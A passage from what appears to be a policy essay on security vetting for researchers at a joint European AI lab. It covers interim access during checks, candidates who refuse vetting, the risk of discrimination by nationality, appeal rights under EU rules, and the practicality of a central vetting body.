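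The lab could let recruits begin with published research while officials vet them. The European Commission can grant temporary access for up to six months after preliminary checks, though not to top-secret documents. Limiting access to the model weights would also reduce delays, because only a small group would need the slowest checks.

Some good candidates will refuse vetting anyway. They may not want a foreign government to read about their debts or their partner's past, and nobody can promise that the files will never leak. AI researchers have other employers to choose from, so the lab would lose more candidates this way than a defence ministry would.

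Discrimination by origin is a more serious objection. The EU Council's rules list a non-EU nationality among the things that may expose a person to pressure. That is sensible as one factor among many, but an anxious official could treat it as a reason to reject everyone born in China or Iran, almost all of whom would be innocent. Rejecting them could also weaken security, since resentment leads some people to spy.

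The lab could guard against this by judging researchers on specific ties, such as a relative whom a foreign service could threaten, and by publishing rejection rates by nationality. An independent panel with access to the evidence could hear appeals. But under the EU's rules, appeals against the national investigation follow the law of the state that carried it out, so researchers investigated by different states could have very different chances of overturning a rejection. A joint lab would have the same problem unless its founders agreed on minimum appeal rights.

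The central vetting body is the least realistic of the five options because states are so reluctant to open their files. It would be more reasonable to ask them for short answers to fixed questions. If a member refuses even that, the lab could still employ its nationals but not give them access to the model weights.
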